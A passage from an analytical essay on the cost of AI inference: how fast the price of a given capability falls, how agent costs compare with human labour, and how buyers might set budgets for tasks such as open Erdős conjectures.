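| HealthAgentBench, Claude Opus 5.5 | Healthcare tasks | $8.23 | 4.1 minutes |
| AutoDataBench | Writing training tasks for AI | $4.81 to $27.69 | 2.4 to 14 minutes |

*Buildrix* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of agent and human costs, because engineers did the same eight tasks and reported taking between 8 and 160 hours on each. Agent runs cost $0.58 on average, and 79 per cent succeeded. Even at eight hours per task, each success would have cost less than 0.1 per cent of an engineer's wages for the same work. The engineers always succeeded and scored somewhat higher, 84 against 78. Their hours are self-reported, but the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for the agents to cost as much as the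 engineers.

In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), the extra tasks solved by using a better model cost much more than the average task solved. Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 of 75 tasks for $136.15, and Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $353.89. The five additional successes therefore cost about $44 each, 12 times Sonnet's average cost per success. Ord worries about this kind of steep rise in cost, though $44 still pays for only 22 minutes of an engineer's time.

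*AutoDataBench* (2026) includes rejected work in its costs. Giving one model, Kimi K3, a longer time limit multiplied its total cost by 3.4 and its output of usable tasks by roughly three, so the cost per usable task stayed around $12. This resembles Greenblatt's proportional range, except that the model produced more tasks rather than longer ones.

These results are strong evidence that AI work in general costs well below what human work does. They are less informative about Ord's trend, which concerns successive models working at the limit of their abilities, where costs may be higher than these low averages.

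The total bill for AI can be large even when the cost per task is low. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated software teams to find the cheapest mix of people and agents. In the median optimal team, agents cost 32 per cent as much as developers, and in about a third of optimal teams they cost at least as much. These figures compare two parts of a budget, not two ways of doing the same task, so they aren't human-cost ratios. Teams with capable agents still cost less than human-only teams in almost every scenario. The agents' ability mattered more than their price per token, because better agents introduced fewer bugs and needed less supervision. Developers working with capable agents spent 88 to 90 per cent of their coding time fixing bugs, while the agents did most of the other coding.

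## How fast the price of a given capability falls

Ord's argument depends on costs staying high for long enough to matter, and Denain's main objection is that they don't. The evidence can look contradictory because researchers measure two different prices, and one can fall for years while the other rises. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of a given level of performance at a given date. The frontier cost is the cost of running the best models available at the time at their best settings.

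Suppose each year's best model costs three times as much per task as the previous year's, and the price of any level of performance falls by 90% a year after a model first reaches it.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best level of year 0 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Best level of year 1 | – | $3 | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| Best level of year 2 | – | – | $9 | $0.90 |
| Best level of year 3 | – | – | – | $27 |

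The price in every row falls over time. But a user who always wants the best model pays $1, then $3, $9 and $27, while a user content with the year 0 level soon pays almost nothing. With a fixed budget of $1, a user in year 3 can afford the best level of year 2.

More generally, let the price of a level fall by a factor f each year after a model first reaches it, and let the frontier cost rise by a factor g. The best level n years from now will cost gⁿ times today's frontier cost, and it will take another n × log g ÷ log f years to come down to today's figure. The share of the frontier's speed at which a fixed budget buys progress is therefore

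log f ÷ (log f + log g)

In the table this comes to 68 per cent.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The capability that a fixed budget buys therefore improves at between 36 per cent of the frontier's speed, if the true factors are 5 and 18, and 68 per cent, if they are 10 and 3, so it falls steadily further behind the best models.

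The researchers also estimated this slowdown directly by holding the cost of running each benchmark constant. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models then improved only about half as fast. On mock AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the slowdown was only 15 to 20 per cent. Ord's claim that progress depends on inference spending therefore fits the science questions in GPQA Diamond much better than it fits mathematics or programming.

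The estimates of frontier cost rest on only seven record holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. A more recent comparison shows a smaller rise. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis paid $3.14 per task to run Claude Fable 5 on its index and $3.69 for Fable 5.1, an 18 per cent increase, even though Anthropic had cut one of its caching charges by 75 per cent.

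### What makes a given level cheaper

A model with half the weights needs about half the computation per token, and better training has repeatedly produced smaller models that match older, larger ones. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

Developers can also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of a model's many blocks of weights. Among the open models that Gundlach and colleagues compared on GPQA Diamond, this design gave the best value at moderate and high accuracy. Models that use all their weights for every token were cheaper at the lowest accuracy but levelled off at about 60 per cent correct. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

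Distillation means training a cheaper model to reproduce the outputs of a more expensive model or procedure. Suppose that a large model needs long reasoning, at $1 per problem, to solve a certain type of problem. The developer runs it on a million such problems, discards the solutions that fail a check and trains a small model on the rest. The small model then solves these problems for 10 cents each, so the developer pays for the long reasoning only when creating the training data. If the whole process costs $1.5 million, it pays for itself after about 1.7 million queries, by the same break-even rule as any other extra training.

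A developer can also repeat this process. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, improved this way. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. Training then taught the network to suggest the better moves straight away, which made the next search stronger.

With a language model, the developer would let the model reason at length, keep the results that pass a check, train the model to reach them with less reasoning, and repeat the process with the improved model. Suppose that using ten times as many tokens adds 15 points to a score, and that training on the results keeps 10 of those points at the original length. Three rounds would add 30 points without raising the cost of a query, whereas gaining 30 points through longer reasoning alone would multiply that cost by a hundred. Ord himself raised this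 possibility in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. It is the most serious threat to his argument, because it uses inference spending to train a better model. But every round needs a reliable check on the results, and even after training, an agent would still have to open files and run tests.

Developers can also train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Denain's reply for Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million for the same score. Allowing for the difference in price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

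Serving software lowers the cost of each token without changing what the model can do. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Paged attention divides each request's memory into small blocks, so less of it sits unused and a chip can serve more requests at once. With sparse attention, the model attends to only part of the preceding text when it generates the next token.

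Hardware contributes less to the fall in price than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30 per cent a year. That rate may be somewhat low for inference, which depends heavily on how fast chips move data. Epoch AI found that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, on an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

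Finally, competition can force companies to accept smaller profit margins. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone may download and run these models, and many companies host the same ones, so none can charge much more than the computation costs. Dividing the yearly fall in price for open-weight models by the hardware trend gives the part due to better algorithms. Comparing the fall for open-weight models with the fall for all models gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking margins. The factors in each column multiply to the total.

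| Yearly fall in price at a given score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Algorithms" here covers all technical improvements other than hardware, including better training data and distillation. Margins can't shrink forever, so the 4.6-fold yearly fall from hardware and algorithms is a better guide to long-term price declines than the totals.

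### Following the cheapest model

To get these figures, Gundlach and colleagues took the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds, t is time in years and β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a given score. Their main results use only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares about cost would choose among those.

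These estimates are very uncertain. The 5.3-fold fall on GPQA Diamond has a 90 per cent interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and the 11.7-fold fall on mock AIME has an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is a 4.7-fold fall, but with only 13 data points, the interval ranges from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. The rate also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

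In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found a faster fall over a longer period. They estimate that the price has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, on five benchmarks: mock AIME, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on the games. By comparison, the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, according to their figure cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

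Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate the result with GPQA Diamond. A model from OpenAI's o3 series released on 31 January 2025 (probably o3-mini, since o3 itself came out in April) scored 75 per cent at a cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The score is adjusted for guessing, so 75 per cent corresponds to about 81 per cent of answers being correct.

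The price in that example fell much faster than average, since the average 13-fold yearly fall would compound to only 47-fold over 18 months. This is partly because prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level of capability. Emberson and Roodman estimate that prices initially fall 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that two years later they fall 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. A company that reaches a new level may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up. But Emberson and Roodman didn't test that explanation, and Pplware reports that the slowdown appeared on only three of the five benchmarks.

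Other estimates vary even more widely. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, tracks the expected cost of a correct answer, including failed attempts. On complex quantitative problems, the lowest such cost roughly halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly falls behind this result at 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. For programming, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* compares scores and costs on two benchmarks. The rate in its title amounts to a fall of about 64-fold each year. GPT-4's result on one of the benchmarks cost about 60 cents, and a later open model matched it for 0.14 cents.

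Some of the largest reported price declines come from the first years of the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford University's finding that the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of more than 280. But GPT-3.5 was a fairly weak model, and hardly anyone was competing to sell one like it at the time.

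### Pricing the whole market

A company that has built its product around one model can't switch every time a cheaper one appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast prices fall across the whole market, adjusted for improving quality, which is closer to what a statistics office would measure. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, linked 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to a capability scale that he fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores.

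The simplest index tracks the price of each model from month to month. By that method, AI prices fell only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and the index doesn't count the improvement. Zhu therefore built a hedonic index, a type economists have long used for computers. It estimates how price varies with quality in each month and compares months at the same quality. This index fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent.

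The entire fall came from better models, because the average posted price rose slightly. Half the movement occurred in February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

| | What it follows | Unit | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score | Benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10× |
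| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | Task | Since 2023 | 13× |
| Zhu | All models with prices and scores | Token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

Part of the gap comes from whether a study tracks only the cheapest model or the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that offered poor value, the yearly fall in price dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on mock AIME. This can't explain the whole gap, since even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies would suggest.

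Measuring price per token instead of per task can distort the result in both directions. In Denain's FrontierMath example, token use fell by a factor of nearly nine but cost fell by a factor of only about three, so the newer model must have cost roughly three times as much per token. An index of token prices would show a price rise, although the user got the same score for a third of the money. A reasoning model with a low price per token can also be expensive to use if it writes ten times as many tokens.

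Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, which is weaker than finding that prices held steady. He had only one count of token use for each model, taken in July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. His series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, and he says his data can't be used to test their result.

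Studies also differ in what they count as the same quality. A small model trained on mathematics can match an older, larger one on mock AIME but still be worse at most other things. A study that uses only that benchmark then records a large price fall, whereas Zhu's scale combines 64 benchmarks and so rates the small model on its overall ability.

Discounted prices may have moved differently from all these estimates. Zhu uses list prices, and large customers often pay less. If their discounts grew, their prices fell faster than his index.

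The price per task is the most relevant measure for Ord's argument, because shortening the reasoning is one of the main ways to make capability gained through long reasoning cheaper. Zhu's slower rate is the better guide for a firm that needs one model to do many different things.

### How long a buyer would have to wait

If a price falls by a factor f each year, it takes log R ÷ log f years to fall by a factor R. A 1,000-fold fall takes this long:

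| Yearly fall | Years |
|---|---|
| 1.7× | 13 |
| 3× | 6.3 |
| 4× | 5.0 |
| 5× | 4.3 |
| 10× | 3.0 |
| 13× | 2.7 |

The differences between the higher rates have surprisingly little effect on the expected wait. If the price falls 13-fold each year instead of fivefold, the expected wait is a year and a half shorter.

These times assume a constant rate. If the fall instead slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stays at 4.7-fold, the price drops 38-fold in the first year, about 350-fold in total by the end of the second, and 1,000-fold after 2.7 years. If a capability is already two years old and still 1,000 times too expensive, its price would take another four and a half years to fall far enough.

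The prices of most capabilities don't have that far to fall. With Claude Opus 5, maximum effort cost about five times as much per task as low effort. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, maximum effort would cost what low effort had cost within nine months to a year. Denain imagines an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. After two years, it would cost $500 if prices fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

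In Ord's hypothetical example, inference scaling makes an hour of human-level work cost $10,000 instead of $1. At these rates, the price would take four to six years to fall to $1, but only two to three to fall to $100, where the system could already compete with well-paid people. That is a real delay, but it is short enough that a forecaster who ignored falling prices would make a large mistake.

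### Ord's forecast and the o3 result

These numbers can be checked against a famous early case of expensive inference. In December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later thought the cost might be nearer $30,000. Both figures are estimates because OpenAI had not set a price for the model at the time.

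In January 2025, Ord estimated that a cost like this would take about five years to fall 1,000-fold, or about fourfold each year. The actual fall was much faster. In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ARC Prize verified as scoring 98 per cent at 52 cents per puzzle. Its score was ten points higher than o3's, and the cost had fallen about 5,800-fold in 14 months if o3 cost $3,000 per puzzle, or 58,000-fold if it cost $30,000.

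No general trend predicts anything like this. At 13-fold a year, $3,000 would have come down only to about $150 over the same period.

The way OpenAI got the score explains much of this. François Chollet's report on the test for ARC Prize describes two runs. In the cheaper one, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 76 per cent for about $20. In the expensive one, it made 1,024 attempts and scored 12 points higher, using 172 times as much computation. When an old model can reach a score only by making many attempts, a somewhat better model can reach it in a few and save nearly the whole cost. Measured from the $20 run, the fall to 52 cents is about 38-fold, or 385-fold if that run was also ten times more expensive than ARC Prize first thought. That is still faster than the average trend, especially since Gemini's score was far higher, but no longer by such a wide margin.

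The same applies to other results that depend on very large inference budgets. The more steeply cost rises with performance at the point where a model first achieves a result, the more the next model can save. Logarithmic returns to inference spending make frontier capabilities expensive, but they also make the price of capabilities just behind the frontier fall quickly.

Another possible explanation for the price fall is tuning to the benchmark. Chollet reported that OpenAI had trained the tested o3 model on 75 per cent of the puzzles in the benchmark's public training set. This is legitimate, since the set is meant to teach the format and ARC Prize scores models on separate, private puzzles. But by 2026 ARC-AGI-1 had been well known for years, and a developer could generate many similar puzzles for training. Whether Google did so isn't public. If such training made Gemini quicker at coloured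 grids in particular, part of the price fall would not carry over to the unfamiliar problems that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

Ord's forecast therefore had the price falling far too slowly for this benchmark, and a fourfold yearly fall was also slower than most later per-task measurements. But this is only one benchmark, and developers had every reason to target it, so we can't infer from it how long prices will take to fall for other work.

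### Reasons the fall may be slower in practice

Benchmark scores may overstate how good small models are. Denain thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. He also suspects that below some size a model can't be a strong general agent, however well a developer distils it. Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per attempt, a large one costs $1, and they score equally on a benchmark. If the small model succeeds on 30 per cent of a company's actual tasks and the large one on 60 per cent, each success costs 33 cents with the small model and $1.67 with the large one. The small model then reduces the cost per success by a factor of five, rather than the factor of ten implied by their equal scores, and it saves nothing on tasks it always fails.

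Contamination can also exaggerate how fast the price of a given ability falls. If benchmark questions leak into training data, newer models look further ahead of older ones than they are. Zhu could test nine of the benchmarks that anchor his scale, and six showed signs consistent with leaks. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998). However, it reduced the estimated annual fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51 under two of his three statistical treatments. Those reductions are large compared with his headline estimate of 0.51, but that estimate comes from the third treatment, where the reduction was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

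Prices can also fall because investors cover AI companies' losses. Nils H. Lehr raised this in a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary and suggested adding the companies' operating losses to the price. The open-weight results are partial evidence against this explanation, because many separate companies host those models and have less reason to sell below cost for long. Prices for open-weight models still fell more than fourfold a year on both benchmarks for which Gundlach and colleagues had data.

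Another commenter expected the cost of finished work to fall more slowly than the price of reaching a benchmark score, because finished work includes retries and human approval. If each $6 attempt takes $30 of an engineer's time to review, a tenfold fall in the price of inference cuts the total cost by only 15 per cent.

Even when technical progress continues, prices may stop falling with it for a while if chips are scarce. They were scarce in November 2026, when Epoch AI described demand as still exceeding supply.

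## Which tasks justify a large budget

Whatever happens to prices, a buyer with a task to do today has to decide how much to spend on it. Logarithmic returns make the answer fairly simple. Suppose that spending C dollars gives a chance of success of a + b ln C, where ln is the natural logarithm, and that a success is worth V dollars. The expected gain is

V(a + b ln C) − C

One more dollar adds about bV/C dollars of expected value. The buyer should keep spending until that falls to one dollar, so the best budget is

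C = bV

Ord's rule of thumb, 30 points per tenfold increase in spending, makes b about 0.13 (0.30 divided by ln 10). At that slope, the buyer should spend about 13 per cent of the value of a success. The starting level a affects whether the task is worth attempting, but not how much to spend on it.

Take a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time at $1 and 80 per cent at $100, and then stops improving.

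| Value of a success | Best budget | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected gain on a $100 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.30 | 23% | $1 | −$92 |
| $100 | $13 | 53% | $40 | −$20 |
| $1,000 | $100 | 80% | $700 | $700 |

On the $100 task, paying for the model's best performance turns a gain of $40 into a loss of $20. The $1,000 task would justify spending $130 if the model kept improving, so the buyer should pay for its best performance on that task. A task worth less than about $4.50 isn't worth giving to this model.

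Harder tasks move the curve to the right. If the model needs $100 to reach 20 per cent and $10,000 to reach 80 per cent, the slope is the same, but spending the full $10,000 makes sense only if a success is worth about $77,000. If the curve is flatter, a success has to be worth more. The effort settings that Artificial Analysis tested added 14 to 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, which would put the best budget at 6 to 8 per cent of the value of a success. A $10,000 budget would then need a success worth between $120,000 and $165,000.

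Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where solutions can be objectively verified, where people need to reason methodically, and where people usually take a long time.

### Where the rule breaks down

The formula assumes that the curve keeps rising. If a model levels off at 50 per cent after $10, spending more gains nothing, even on a task worth $1 million.

It also assumes that a failure costs only the computation. If a failure also does L dollars of damage, the best budget rises to b(V + L), but the task may no longer be worth attempting. With V and L both at $100, the best budget on the first curve is $26, which gives a 62 per cent chance of success. The buyer still loses about a dollar on average, so it would be better not to use the model.

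*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the software around an agent. The value of switching to a better set-up is V times the extra verified successes, plus L times the reduction in faulty results that pass as good ones, minus the extra running cost. A set-up that completes no more tasks can still be worth paying for if it lets fewer faulty results through.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, rank models by the cost of a query plus a charge for each mistake. They estimate the charge for a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. An average payout of about $500,000 and a roughly one in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a claim give $333 per error. On Ord's slope, avoiding a $333 mistake would justify spending about $43 on a diagnosis. The estimate is surely too low for society as a whole, because it includes what the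 doctor pays but not the harm to patients who never sue.

One paper compared three reasoning models with three others on 500 hard mathematics problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and made far fewer mistakes. If waiting costs nothing, they were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents. The paper's abstract puts this threshold at one cent, but its plotted results and the discussion of them give 20. A mistake that makes someone redo five minutes of work costs 20 cents at a wage of $2.40 an hour, so the reasoning models were easily worth their price for most paid work. However, the models date from 2025, and their training data may have included similar problems.

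The cost in the formula also has to include human review. If each $1 attempt takes $30 of an engineer's time to check, even the first attempt at a task worth $100 is worth making only if its chance of success is above 31 per cent.

*READY or Not* (2026) counts human review and intervention in an agent's operating cost. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, cites its finding that equally accurate agents can need different amounts of human assessment to meet the same standard. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a lower cost per run can raise total spending if people have to redo more of the work. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found that the cost per solved task depended mainly on the success rate, and much less on the cost per run. Two of the best ways to lower the cost per solved task were to show the agent the simulated result of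 each proposal and to give it enough output tokens while keeping it informed of how many it had left.

A cheap and reliable check has the opposite effect, because the model can stop as soon as it succeeds. The buyer then sets a limit and usually pays less. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the general principle, which is to compare the value of stopping now with the value of the best next step, including whatever could follow it. On the first curve, the buyer pays the next dollar only if the task is still unsolved, so the limit becomes

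C = bV/(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the model has succeeded by then. For the $100 task, the limit rises from $13 to about $41. The model succeeds 69 per cent of the time, the average bill is under $19, and the expected gain rises from $40 to about $50. Being able to check an answer cheaply thus justifies a much larger maximum budget, even when the answer itself is worth no more.

### What a success is worth

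If a person could do the task reliably and in time, a success is worth no more to the buyer than that person would charge. For example, suppose a job takes an hour for an engineer who charges $120 an hour. On the first curve, it justifies spending at most about $16 on computation, which gives a 56 per cent chance of success. If the engineer does the job whenever the model fails, the average cost is about $69 instead of $120. Spending more on the model would raise that average, because each extra dollar would save less than a dollar of the engineer's time.

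*Cost-of-Pass* uses the same ceiling. For each problem, it takes the lower of a model's expected cost per correct answer and a human expert's fee. The table gives the average of these lower amounts for each of several models.

| | Two-digit addition | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small model | $0.00005 | $18.58 | $15.33 |
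| GPT-4o, a large model | $0.0023 | $14.07 | $14.01 |
| o1, a reasoning model | $0.019 | $8.07 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model | $0.0011 | $8.18 | $2.03 |

For addition, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama model and was no more useful. On the competition problems, a correct answer cost less than a fifth as much with o1 as with Llama, because a buyer using Llama would have needed the expert so often. The same study found that taking a majority vote over several answers, or having a model revise its own work, rarely saved enough to justify the extra computation.

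Zellinger and Thomson object that the measure treats repeated attempts as independent. *Cost-of-Pass* mostly avoids this by estimating a separate success rate for each problem, and it assigns an infinite cost to any problem the model never solves.

The cost of human labour is only an upper limit on what a task is worth, and much of what AI does is worth far less. A person might take half an hour to summarise a long newsletter, at a cost of $60, but a reader may value the summary at 20 cents. On Ord's slope, that summary justifies spending less than three cents. *Work Agents* warns against using human working hours or data labellers' pay to measure economic value.

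The cost of human labor doesn't set an upper limit on the budget for work that no person can do, or that no person can do soon enough, as with a security fault that attackers are already exploiting. In these cases the buyer has to estimate what the result is worth, which is harder than looking up a wage.

### Results that many people can use

The cost of a query doesn't recur when its result can be reused, which is an exception to Ord's first premise, that inference costs recur with every use.

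Suppose a company has a million invoices to sort. Having a model read each one at 4.4 cents, the price of the cheap request in the first section, would cost $44,000. If the company instead spends $500 having the model write and test a sorting program, the cost is a twentieth of a cent per invoice, and next year's invoices need no inference. This works only if the invoices are regular enough for an ordinary program to sort, but much office work is that regular.

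A result that many people share can justify a budget that none of them would pay alone. If a faster version of some software is worth 50 cents to each of 200,000 users, V is $100,000 and the best budget on Ord's slope is $13,000, or 6.5 cents per user. The same arithmetic applies to training, where the cost of one expensive computation is spread over everyone who benefits.

In METR's NanoGPT test, Claude Opus 4.8 found a 1.5 per cent speedup on a budget of up to $10,000. That would be a poor bargain for anyone training one small model, but if the same changes worked on $100 million of training, they would save $1.5 million. Improvements to small models often don't carry over to large ones, so the developer would also have to pay to test the changes on a larger model.

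A large budget is also easier to justify when the buyer can profit from the result. A software company can charge its users for a faster program, but a mathematician who publishes a proof gives it away. A result's value to everyone may justify a large budget even when its value to the buyer does not, which is the usual reason for public research funding. Some results also need a lot of further work before anyone benefits. Most drug candidates fail in testing, so a company should value a new candidate at a small fraction of what a finished drug would earn.

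### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

Mathematics provides some of the best-documented spending on problems that people haven't been able to solve. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions that remain open, which Thomas Bloom catalogues. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 of these conjectures, all unsolved as of August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

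A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3 per cent success rate.

That figure wrongly assumes that Astra's failed attempts stopped at $300. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each, which brought the cost of the whole run to about $37,000. The accidentally larger budget also produced a third solution, for $405, which the researchers left out of the official score. Including that one, the run cost an average of about $12,000 per solution.

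The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up, which brought the number of solved conjectures to five. Astra settled one of these, a question dating from 1931, by finding a counterexample. The computation for all attempts cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved conjecture.

Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures with $300 per conjecture and 5 with an average of about $3,200, a gain of about 4 percentage points for a roughly tenfold increase in budget. At that rate of improvement, the budget rule roughly justifies spending $300 per conjecture if a solution is worth at least about $16,000, and $3,200 if it is worth at least about $170,000. At $120 an hour, those values would buy a little over three weeks and about eight months of skilled work. Mathematicians had tried many of these problems for decades, so even the higher value may be reasonable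 for the best of them. But the rate of improvement is very uncertain, because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan and some of the money was spent solving the same conjectures again.

The results also varied widely between conjectures. Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271, and another in all four. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. If the researchers had known in advance which problems Astra could solve, they could have saved most of the money.

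Part of the money went toward writing the answers in Lean so that they could be checked. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier Erdős problem, in which an AI-generated proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from an advanced result that nobody had yet written in Lean, and later proofs can reuse that work.

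By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Anyone willing to wait two months would have had those answers for free. Whether to pay for a query now therefore depends on how much it is worth to have the result sooner. If prices fall by 90 per cent a year, a $10,000 query is worth running today only if having the answer a year early is worth more than $9,000.

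### Which problem should get the next attempt

A buyer with many problems and one budget also has to decide how to divide it. Giving the hardest problems the most computation seems natural, and Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found at least 13 papers that propose some version of this. It is often a mistake. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the buyer has already assigned it k attempts, one more adds

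p(1 − p)ᵏ

to the chance of solving it. With nine attempts already assigned, a tenth adds 3.9 percentage points if p is 10 per cent. It adds only about 0.1 points if p is 50 per cent, because one of the first nine has almost certainly succeeded. It also adds only about 0.1 points if p is 0.1 per cent, because the tenth will almost certainly fail as well. The money does most good on problems of middling difficulty.

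Bae compared several published rules for dividing attempts among problems with the best possible division, using mathematics, programming and formal proofs. Among the rules that favour hard problems, the best achieved at least half of the possible improvement over an equal split when the model could already solve most of the problems. These rules achieved at most 13 per cent of the possible improvement when the model failed on most problems, even when Bae gave them the true success rates.

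When a program could check the answers, knowing roughly which problems were solvable helped a great deal. Using a related model's past results as a guide raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14 to 27 per cent, with a budget of 16 attempts per problem. Without such a guide, no method beat cycling through the unsolved problems. The guide's advantage almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5 per cent of bad answers. These tests used fairly small or old models, so the gains may differ for current reasoning models.

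Bae counts every solved problem equally. If problems differ in value, the buyer can multiply the formula by each problem's value, V. In the example above, the next attempt should go to the problem with a 0.1 per cent chance if solving it is worth at least 40 times as much as solving the one with a 10 per cent chance.

### Cheap requests and routing

Most requests are worth much less than a theorem. If a good answer to a shopper's question earns an online shop one cent on average, the rule gives a budget of 0.13 cents. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, that buys about 33 output tokens, enough for a sentence or two with no reasoning. The shop would do better to use a cheaper model.

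A smaller or newer model needn't be worse, either. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,993 medical requests, ranging from exam questions to corrections of medical text. Their company's reasoning model, WiNGPT-3.0, cost $3.47 for the whole set and scored 69.6. Its newer WiNGPT-3.5 cost $0.34 and scored 76.2, with less than a quarter of the output. The company was testing its own models, and the costs cover only chips, electricity and maintenance. Even the more expensive model cost about a tenth of a cent per request, so switching would save a few dollars for a clinic with a few thousand requests and millions for a service with billions.

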